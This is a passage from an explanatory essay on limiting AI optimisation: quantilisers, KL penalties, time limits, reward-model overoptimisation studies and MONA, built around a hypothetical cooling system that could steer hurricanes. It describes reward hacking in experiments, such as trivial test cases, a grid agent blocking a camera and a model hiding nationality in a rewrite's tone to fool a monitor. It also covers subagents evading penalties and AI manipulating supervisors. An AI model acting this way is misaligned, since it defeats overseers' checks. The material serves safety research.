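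The best setting here is q = 1/8, the share of plans that do the task. The system then always cools the building and is no more likely to steer a hurricane than a random plan. Lowering q to 2⁻¹⁰ makes steering 128 times as likely and raises the expected score by less than 0.00001. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

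*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a reward threshold for a related problem, in which a system observes a false reward in some states of the world. The system explores every state, then settles in one picked at random from those whose observed reward is above the threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupted states. If one state in 10,000 has a false reward, the threshold is 0.99. The method depends on genuine high-reward states being much more common than false ones, and the designer has to estimate how common the false ones are.

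A designer can approximate a quantiliser by drawing many plans from γ, ranking them and picking at random from the top. Drawing N plans and taking the best is simpler still. A plan must be drawn to be chosen, so its chance of being chosen is at most N times its share of γ. This is the quantiliser's bound with N in place of 1/q. For the same bound, however, this method achieves less than a quantiliser. The best of 8 random plans cools the building only 66% of the time, while a quantiliser with q = 1/8 always does.

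One commenter suggested avoiding the very top plans by sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. In the illustration, removing the top 2⁻²⁰ of plans would eliminate steering. Another commenter doubted that excluding the top plans would help much in practice, because a goal that makes them bad will usually make the slightly lower ones bad too.

### Where the quantiliser's bound stops being useful

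The bound assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey extends it to hidden effects that may also be good, by up to an amount c. If the average hidden loss in the reference distribution is at most k, the quantiliser's expected hidden loss is at most

k/q + (1/q − 1) × c

The second term is there because large benefits can cancel out large harms in an average. Suppose the world is so chaotic that every cooling plan shifts the hurricanes, and half the plans kill 1,000 people while the other half save 1,000. The average effect is zero, but the harm alone averages 500 deaths per plan. With q = 2⁻¹⁰, the original bound would allow 512,000 expected deaths, which guarantees nothing because none of these plans could kill more than 1,000 people.

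If no one can predict which plans will kill people and which will save lives, the designer can treat each plan's expected effect as zero, and the problem goes away. It returns as forecasts improve, as it did for penalties on foreseeable effects. Even then, the quantiliser would favour the deadly plans only if they tended to have higher task scores.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound in another way. Suppose that steering a hurricane takes one particular sequence of 20 daily choices between two fan settings. A random plan has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of producing that sequence. But if a system applies q = 1/2 to each day separately, it can choose either setting on any given day, because each makes up half of that day's reference distribution. It can therefore follow the whole sequence and be certain to steer the hurricane, even though each choice looks harmless on its own.

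The designer can prevent this by applying q to plans for the whole summer. But if the task takes 3 bits of optimisation a day for 90 days, the system needs a q of 2⁻²⁷⁰ to do it reliably. The chance of steering is still about one in a million, as long as steering is independent of cooling. But the worst-case bound now multiplies the harm by 2²⁷⁰, which makes the bound useless. A better reference distribution avoids the need for such a small q. If γ contains only the plans of skilled operators, all of which cool the building, q can stay close to 1.

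*Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted distribution would come from. Any errors in the distribution carry over to the system's behaviour. For example, if γ counts each hurricane-steering plan 1,024 times, a quantiliser with q = 2⁻¹⁰ steers hurricanes one time in 8 instead of one in 8,192. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantiliser has no particular reason to keep the same restriction when it improves itself or builds another system.

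### A penalty on KL divergence

A softer alternative to a cap is to penalise how far the system's distribution of plans, π, has moved from γ. The system maximises

expected U − λ × KL(π‖γ)

Developers commonly add this kind of penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning, where γ is the model before that training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the form is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

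*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best distribution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one plan to another must not change the total, so the quantity

U(plan) − λ × log(π(plan)/γ(plan))

has to be the same for every plan. Rearranging gives

π(plan) ∝ γ(plan) × exp(U(plan)/λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets γ as a prior belief and the exponential as evidence from the reward. A high score makes a plan more likely, but the increase starts from the plan's probability under γ.

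If λ is the penalty per bit, the exponential becomes 2^(U/λ). In the data-centre illustration, the odds of steering against ordinary cooling are then 2^(0.05/λ − 20). The odds are even at λ = 0.0025, where steering and ordinary cooling also tied under the simple per-bit penalty. At 0.005 they are 1 in 1,024, and at 0.05 they are about 1 in 500,000, while the system still cools the building more than 99.99% of the time. At 0.30 it cools the building only 53% of the time. The KL penalty therefore works over a similar range of λ to the simple per-bit penalty, but the system's behaviour changes gradually instead of switching at a threshold.

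It doesn't have the quantiliser's guarantee, because KL divergence is an average over the system's choices. A system can make a rare plan far more likely while adding little to the divergence, as long as it still chooses the plan only occasionally. The table compares three ways of limiting the distance from γ. Each limit is just loose enough to allow a quantiliser with q = 1/8, and steering has probability 2⁻²⁰ under γ.

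| What the designer limits | Limit | Highest chance of steering allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3 bits | 18% |
| χ² divergence | 7 | 0.26% |
| Largest ratio of π to γ | 8 | 0.0008% |

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average, over γ, of the squared ratio of π to γ, minus 1. Because the ratio is squared, a large ratio on a rare plan adds a lot to the divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use it in *Correlated Proxies* to prove a lower bound on how much a system improves by the standard the designer cares about. They assume that this standard and the task score are correlated under the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be.

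Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing two policies by the states they reach and the actions they take there, instead of by the actions alone. This suits the hurricane problem, because a system could choose only slightly unusual fan settings every hour and still end up with a storm where ordinary cooling would hardly ever put it. A comparison of states would detect this only if the designer's description of a state included the storm.

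KL's weakness is more serious when the score is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task score that equals a plan's true value plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, a system can reach any expected score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy while achieving no more true value than that policy.

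For example, suppose a random plan has an error above t with probability 1/t². A system that raises this probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to its expected score. When t is 1,000, this takes roughly 0.09 nats of optimisation. When t is a million, the same gain takes only 0.00016 nats. The system can therefore achieve the same gain with less optimisation by looking for rarer and more extreme errors.

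Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this, and the data-centre score never exceeds 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL penalty limits the ratio of π to γ to at most 2^(1/λ), where λ is the penalty per bit. At λ = 0.05 that limit is about a million, compared with 8 for the quantiliser with q = 1/8, although both policies nearly always cool the building. The actual ratio in the illustration is only 16, because good cooling plans are common, but the designer would have to know in advance that they are common to rely on the lower ratio.

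### When the reference distribution is an imitator

The reference distribution is often a model that has learned to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that penalising KL divergence from an imitator is an unreliable safeguard, even if the people it imitates were perfectly safe. In an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal imitator has too little evidence to determine what its demonstrators would do, so it gives some probability to many actions they would never take. Behaviour that is simple to describe, such as "get the highest reward from now on", should be especially hard for it to rule out.

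Their theorem concerns events that have not happened before. After such an event, there is a policy with a nearly maximal score whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the system's whole lifetime, is no more than about

K(goal) + K(event) + K(a number used in the search) + a constant

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose the event is the first day above 45°C and the total comes to 100 bits. A lifetime limit above 100 bits would permit a policy that imitates the operators until that day and afterwards does whatever maximises the reward, including steering hurricanes, even if no operator had ever considered changing the weather.

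More training data helps very little. It gives some events a precedent, so the simplest unprecedented event needs a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues show that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that can't be built, so its numbers don't apply to real models. The reasoning also applies to a quantiliser, since a plan to which γ wrongly gives some probability becomes up to 1/q times as likely.

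### Limits on time and computation

All of these methods require a reference distribution, and a limit on time does not. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed letting the system choose a time T at which its work ends, and having it maximise

U(T) − λT

U is bounded and depends on the state of the world at T. The system stops once further work would improve the score too slowly to offset the penalty for time. It never has a reason to run longer than the range of U divided by λ. With scores from 0 to 1 and λ set to 0.01 a day, that is 100 days. Because the system chooses T, the designer doesn't have to guess when returns will start to diminish.

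This penalty can stop slow forms of steering. Suppose ordinary cooling reaches 0.90 after one day, while the attack on the industrial nations reaches 0.95 only after 101 days, when lower emissions have begun to help. Any penalty λ above 0.0005 a day makes ordinary cooling score higher. But if the job is to keep the building cool for a 90-day summer, both plans last 90 days and incur the same penalty of 90λ. The penalty then cancels out of the comparison, just as the constant M did for the movement of air.

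Time limits leave other problems open. The system still chooses the best combination of plan and stopping time, so its search can be as intense as before. It also needs something harmless to do after T. If it is never quite certain that T has passed, it may keep acting in case the score still counts, and its behaviour may become stranger as that becomes less likely. Linsefors considered adding a reward for being switched off at T, but found no good objective definition of "switched off" and instead relied on what a human judge would say.

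Limiting computation restricts the search more directly. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* argues that penalising the computation a program uses during training would count against programs that only pretend to be good so they can pursue their own objectives later. Similarly, a cooling system with a tight enough limit on computation could not run a weather forecast. If the system searches by drawing plans at random, 1,000 draws have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a plan that both cools and steers.

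A more efficient search could find such a plan within the same budget, as the simulation of Hurricane Fiona suggests, and a trained network may need hardly any search. The system might also pass the work to another machine. Naiff and Goel describe this problem for impact penalties on gaining power, where the system can build a subagent (a separate system that acts on its behalf) whose abilities the penalty doesn't count. Linsefors preferred physical time to computing steps partly because time keeps passing while another machine does the work.

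### Mild optimisation against impact penalties

Quantilisers and time limits are examples of mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without maximising it. One argument for preferring it to impact penalties appears to come from Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents. An impact penalty changes what the system maximises, but the system may still maximise it as hard as it can. If the penalty has a gap, a strong optimiser will tend to find a plan that exploits it. A slightly wrong penalty could even make the system's goal worse than having no penalty.

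A penalty on each bit of optimisation has this weakness too. Suppose one plan in 2⁴⁰ steers hurricanes in a way that the measure overlooks, so the system gets a score of 0.95 and is penalised for only 3 bits. After the penalty, this plan scores higher than ordinary cooling at every value of λ, and a system that searches all the plans will choose it. A quantiliser with q = 1/8 would choose it only about once in 2³⁷ decisions, even though the designer does not know it exists.

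The best reply is that a mild optimiser makes no effort to avoid harm. Suppose one plan in 1,000 cools the building but overloads the local power grid, and these plans score slightly better than other ordinary cooling plans because they run every fan at full power. A quantiliser with q = 2⁻¹⁰ might choose one of them almost every time without exceeding its bound. An impact penalty that counts power cuts would steer the system away from these plans. Demski seems to have accepted this point, but regarded negligence as an easier problem than a strong optimiser looking for gaps.

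Another critic argued that a quantiliser performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose plan has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits, and that researchers had already found limits on a system's output unsatisfactory. With q = 2⁻¹⁰, the quantiliser could effectively choose the best of about 1,000 plans. This comparison describes its power fairly, but its safety comes from the source of the plans. A random sample of 1,000 plans from a trusted source will rarely include an attack, whereas a hostile planner might write only attacks.

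Neither approach gives the system information about what people want, and both require the designer to choose a setting that trades safety against usefulness. The designer can also combine them, because the quantiliser's bound holds however the system ranks its plans. The designer can rank plans by U − λ·I, where I is an impact penalty for known dangers such as power cuts, and then pick at random from the top fraction q. Plans that exploit a gap in the penalty are still at most 1/q times as likely as they are in γ. For a designer who has a trustworthy reference distribution, combining the methods is better than relying on either alone.

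### Plans that should go to a person

A penalty per bit is a poor way to decide some cases, such as a plan with both a large excess of optimisation and a large gain. In these cases, the system should continue ordinary cooling while a person examines its proposal. If a plan takes 20 bits more than the task requires and adds 0.05 to the score, refusing it loses little. If it adds 0.50 in a heat wave, it could be a valuable new fan design or an attack, and the number of bits would be the same either way. A person can find out which it is by checking how the plan achieves the gain.

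Review also makes sense when the possible harm is too large to accept at the probability the method allows. A 1 in 8,192 chance of an attack that would kill a million people amounts to 122 expected deaths. The designer could reduce this to about one by using q = 1/8, but if a task requires a smaller q, someone should approve each plan before the system carries it out.

The reference distribution may also be uninformative in a new situation, so the bits calculated from it mean little. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain what its demonstrators would do. On the first day above 45°C, it would ask an operator instead of spreading its probability over actions that no operator would take. They show that, in theory, a system kept close to this imitator avoids the failure they found. But the exact method is intractable, and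 they had no way to test the proposal in practice.

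## What experiments show about limiting optimisation

Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a penalty on optimisation. People compare pairs of responses from a starting model and pick the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make its responses score higher, usually with the KL penalty from the previous section. Here, the reward model's score is the task score U, and the starting model is the reference distribution γ.

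The reward model only approximates what people want, and it is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on. The penalty is meant to keep the language model producing such responses. Researchers can test whether this works by scoring the language model's responses with a more accurate judge than the reward model.

### Optimisation in best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is again to draw n responses and keep the best, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. It needs no further training of the language model, and its KL divergence has an exact formula:

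KL = log n − (n − 1)/n nats

The formula follows from ranking all the starting model's possible responses on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all fall below it. KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen responses. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula if no two responses tie.

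For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. The best responses become 16 times as likely, which is 4 bits, but the average also includes lower-ranked responses. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.

### When the true score starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this number grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

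The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model cancel them. If α is 1.2 and β is 0.4 in best-of-n sampling, the best of 16 responses has a true score of 0.89, close to the peak of 0.90. The best of 1,000 scores 0.55, and the best of 22,000 is no better than a random response.

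Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. That was a fair test, though it covered only about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score and reduced its later decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

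Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce both the gain and the decline. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. A limit that suits one method could be far too strict or too loose for another. They also found that, at any given KL divergence during reinforcement learning, the true score was the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. They thought this result might depend on their training settings.

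### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a true score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

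Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the limit should depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

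The part with K limits what optimisation can achieve even with perfect information. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K). For the best of 16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, which is fairly close to 1.77, the average of the highest of 16 normal draws.

The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. However strongly a system optimises, it can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. Raising K beyond that point is useless in theory, and with an imperfect reward model it risks lowering the true score. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 100 times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats.

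The experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result hardly distinguishes it from the square root, but the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models when the labels had no noise. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled responses, without training the language model. The rule also gives only the rate at which a limit should grow, because a designer would rarely know p.

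### Rare, extreme errors

These curves describe reward models whose errors are mostly of ordinary size. The previous section covered a proof by Kwa and colleagues that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the designer can make the true value as high as they like by relaxing the penalty.

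To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Starling's scores for the language model's text looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores for the random sequences were harder to interpret.

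They also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A system under a KL limit would gain far more by choosing good ordinary responses.

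This is encouraging for those two models, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably aren't independent of the true value. They describe how a fixed KL limit might fail if a score had extreme errors. A system could raise its score by making its occasional exploits more extreme while letting the quality of its other responses fall. Many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, so a score based on something like profit could behave very differently from a reward model that rates text.

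### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the reasoning behind their theorem about imitators on a language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student in a written conversation, and a system built on the same model played the teacher. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning to elicit positive-sounding replies from the student, and a separate small model rated each reply from 0 to 1.

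Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on each token, but could not find a weight that worked. A low penalty had no effect once the system had found a high-scoring strategy, and a high one kept the system from ever learning such a strategy. They replaced the penalty with a cap of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to answer with nothing, which the rater scored as neutral (0.5), and the short exchanges left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning. After a few empty messages, the starting model was also likely to send more, so the teacher could keep sending them with almost no further divergence.

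GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the starting model a better teacher than the 10-nat system in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat system in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total cap, empty messages were as common as in shorter ones under the 10-nat cap and more common under the 20-nat cap, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. A limit on KL divergence per token can therefore still allow a large change in behaviour.

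A cap of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the starting model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The system had stayed close to a model of people but did not behave like real people. In principle, a system can match such a model exactly and still be infinitely far from the people the model imitates. Suppose that operators never steer hurricanes, but a model trained to imitate them gives steering a probability of one in a million. A system that steers with exactly that probability has a KL divergence of zero from the model and infinity from the operators.

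The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can fit within a small KL limit, but it does not show that the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues' reason for comparing states as well as actions is clearest in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. The task score put too much weight on the price of insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so a penalty that compared doses was very small, but it left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

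Their bound uses the χ² divergence between the states and actions of the two policies. If the task score and the true score have correlation r under the base policy, then

gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × (gain in task score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For example, suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the task score by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, the true score must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the formula gives a negative number and no longer guarantees an improvement.

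Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments:

- in a traffic simulator, the task score was average speed, and a system without a limit kept cars waiting on slip roads so that the motorway stayed clear
- in a pandemic simulator, the task score left out the political cost of some decisions
- in the diabetes simulator, it put too much weight on the cost of insulin
- for a chatbot, a small reward model provided the task score and a larger one provided the true score
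- in a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, standing in a sprinkler made all the plants appear watered

The table gives the median true score over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions | χ², actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
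| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Comparing states adds nothing for a chatbot that gives one response, so its last two columns show the same measurement. In the other environments, including states helped more than switching from KL to χ² did. KL worked fairly well when it compared states and actions, scoring −48.9 in the diabetes simulator. A version that compared only states had the best result for the pandemic, −10.24. χ² had its clearest advantage in the tomato grid, where it scored 9.17 against 6.86 for KL on states and actions.

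These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true score. A designer who doesn't know the true score would have to estimate r or guess a weight. χ² and comparisons of states performed well over a wider range of weights, so a poor guess would do less harm. The method also needs an additional neural network to estimate how often each policy reaches each state, because there is no direct formula.

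### Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

A designer can also limit how many steps the optimisation covers without changing its strength. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. The forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards.

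This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses an early action to set up a loophole that it exploits later. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the loophole, because an action that prepares for one earns nothing extra unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

In the first test, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial test cases, so bad code looked good. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

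In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It summarised the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

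In the third test, a simple agent on a grid earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. An agent trained with MONA did not do this, so it missed the second point but avoided a small penalty for the extra moves. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and agents that optimised far ahead blocked the camera. When the overseer's forecasts were noisy, agents that optimised only one step ahead sometimes failed to finish the task, but some intermediate number of steps still worked.

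A longer horizon usually makes a system more capable and more likely to find a multi-step loophole, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues built a decision problem in which a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

The loan test also showed that MONA can fail when approval depends on results. The researchers based their approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made loan decisions from it, and the trained model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. MONA also doesn't prevent loopholes that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers.

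MONA's main drawback is that it excludes good strategies whose value the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a theoretical reason to accept such a drawback. They set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Constraining the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. As in the experiments with reward models, it is difficult for the designer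 to find that amount without going past it.

### From words to weather

The KL divergence between two language models measures how differently they choose words, which can differ greatly from how rare the resulting outcomes are. If the starting model would agree half the time to switch on the weather-control machine from an earlier section, a trained model that always agrees has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, less than choosing the best of 16 responses produces. A model that writes its maintenance reports in verse could move hundreds of nats from the starting model without affecting the weather any more than before. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that distance from a starting policy is not tied to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is.

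If the same words always have the same chances of leading to each outcome, the KL divergence between the trained and starting models' outcomes cannot exceed the KL divergence between their words. Limiting the divergence in words therefore restricts how far training can shift the path of storms, but only relative to what the starting model would have caused. It offers no protection if the starting model would have switched on the machine half the time.

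As with a quantiliser, the limit has to apply to the whole summer rather than to each hour. Even a strict-looking allowance of 0.1 nats an hour adds up to 216 nats over 90 days, far more than the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment needed to abandon ordinary conversation.

Of these results, the comparison of states applies best to the data centre, because hourly fan settings resemble insulin doses. The comparison still works despite chaos as long as the description of a state includes storms, because ordinary cooling should scatter storms much as the base policy does. The designer would have to simulate enough summers to tell whether storms were being scattered or steered.

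MONA could help without any measure of storms. If operators approve each day's fan settings because they expect those settings to cool the building well, training does not reward the system for a hurricane that arrives a week later. That protection would disappear if the operators based their approval on how the summer turned out. MONA also limits only what this training rewards, so a system that had already learned to steer storms might continue to do so.

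The curves of true score against KL are less useful for setting a limit on hurricane steering. Researchers found the peak using a judge that gave the true score, and averages over sampled responses mostly reveal common errors. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their reward models on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, or 2²⁰ responses in total. In the data-centre illustration, one plan in 2²⁰ steers a hurricane. A random sample of plans as large as their test set would contain one such plan on average, and would contain none about 37% of the time.

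## When heavy optimisation signals manipulation

Suppose the data-centre system proposes a plan with 20 bits of excess optimisation. To conclude that the plan is manipulative, the designer has to infer first that the system selected the plan for its improbable result, and second that people would object to a result that took so much optimisation to reach. The evidence for the first inference can be very strong, but the second fails for many of the tasks that people most want AI systems to do.

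### Why an improbable chain suggests a purpose

Suppose a cooling plan sends hurricanes into the industrial nations through a chain of ten events, and that without steering, each event would follow the last about one time in four. The whole chain would happen by chance about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. Suppose also that the designer thought beforehand that one system in 1,000 would aim hurricanes at these nations, and that such a system would succeed half the time. If the hurricanes arrive, the odds that the system aimed them are about 525 to 1.

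The case for manipulation is even stronger if the plan makes no sense without the chain of ten events. Running every fan on a cold night wastes electricity unless something useful follows. If the only benefit comes from a storm turning towards a city a week later, the system probably chose the plan because of the storm. An ordinary cooling plan would still cool the building if one of the ten events failed to happen.

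However, these odds are correct only if the reference distribution γ is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the designer has overlooked something about the weather that year, and that in that case ordinary cooling would send hurricanes to the same places one time in ten. The probability that the system aimed the hurricanes then falls from 99.8% to about 33%. Raising the measurement from 20 bits to 40 would hardly change this, because the main alternative explanation is now a mistake in γ.

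### Cures, proofs and chip designs

Even when the designer can be sure that a system selected its plan for an improbable result, that result may be what people asked for. Every step of a mathematical proof also has to hold. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts 1,000 symbols long. Even if 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them prove a given theorem, finding one takes 4,000 bits of optimisation, compared with 20 for the attack on the industrial nations. Finding a drug that only one candidate molecule in a billion could match takes about 30 bits. Working chip designs are also a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their parts.

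Counting only excess optimisation helps when the designer knows how much the task requires. For the proof, an estimate that is 1% too low produces 40 bits of apparent excess, twice as much as the hurricane attack. A more competent reference planner would reduce the total, but if nobody has proved the theorem, there are no human proofs to build one from.

It is more useful to check where the improbable result lies. A proof is an improbable piece of text, but someone can check it without knowing how the system found it. Producing the proof need not make anything else in the world unusual, so a measure based on side variables would give about 0 bits. The same is largely true of a chip design. A cure is more difficult because it is meant to change who lives and who dies, so a measure based on deaths would flag a successful one. The designer would have to exempt the deaths that the cure should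 prevent while still watching for other changes, which again requires describing the intended outcome.

### How many flagged plans are manipulative

False alarms matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is manipulative, and a test flags 90% of manipulative plans and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 plans, 100 are manipulative and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest plans. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged plans, about 1.8%, are manipulative.

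The test is still informative. A flagged plan is 18 times as likely to be manipulative as a plan picked at random, and only about one unflagged plan in 9,500 is manipulative. A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to review the plan, if the operators can review about 57 plans for each manipulative one they find, but it is weak grounds for accusing the system of trickery or rejecting the plan automatically.

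The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is:

| Manipulative plans among all plans | Manipulative plans among flagged plans |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

If manipulation stays at 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to 0.09% before half the flagged plans are manipulative. Adding a second test with the same error rates would raise the manipulative share from 1.8% to about 24% among plans that both tests flag, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Running the same measure twice would not raise the share, because an honest proof is just as improbable the second time.

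The 5% is also an average over different kinds of work. A measure of optimisation might flag no routine cooling plans but nearly every plan for a new drug. In drug research, a flag would then be almost useless for telling honest plans from manipulative ones, since both would receive one.

### Harm that takes only a few bits

The test could also miss far more than 10% of manipulative plans, because some harms are easy to cause. Switching on the weather-control machine from an earlier section takes 1 bit of optimisation if half of all plans do it. Real buildings have valves, alarms and backup generators that a single command can operate. Cheating can also be easy. In the TRACE experiments, models that exploited a loophole needed less of their reasoning than honest models did.

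A system can also cause harm easily by persuading people. An operator with the authority to open a valve or approve a plan may do so if the system makes a good enough case. Filan's test cases include one called Supervisor Manipulation. Whether a measure of optimisation could detect such manipulation depends on how hard it is to change someone's mind.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten UK policy proposals. The humans included elite competitive debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a tournament among 1,154 online workers. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and researched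 them in advance.

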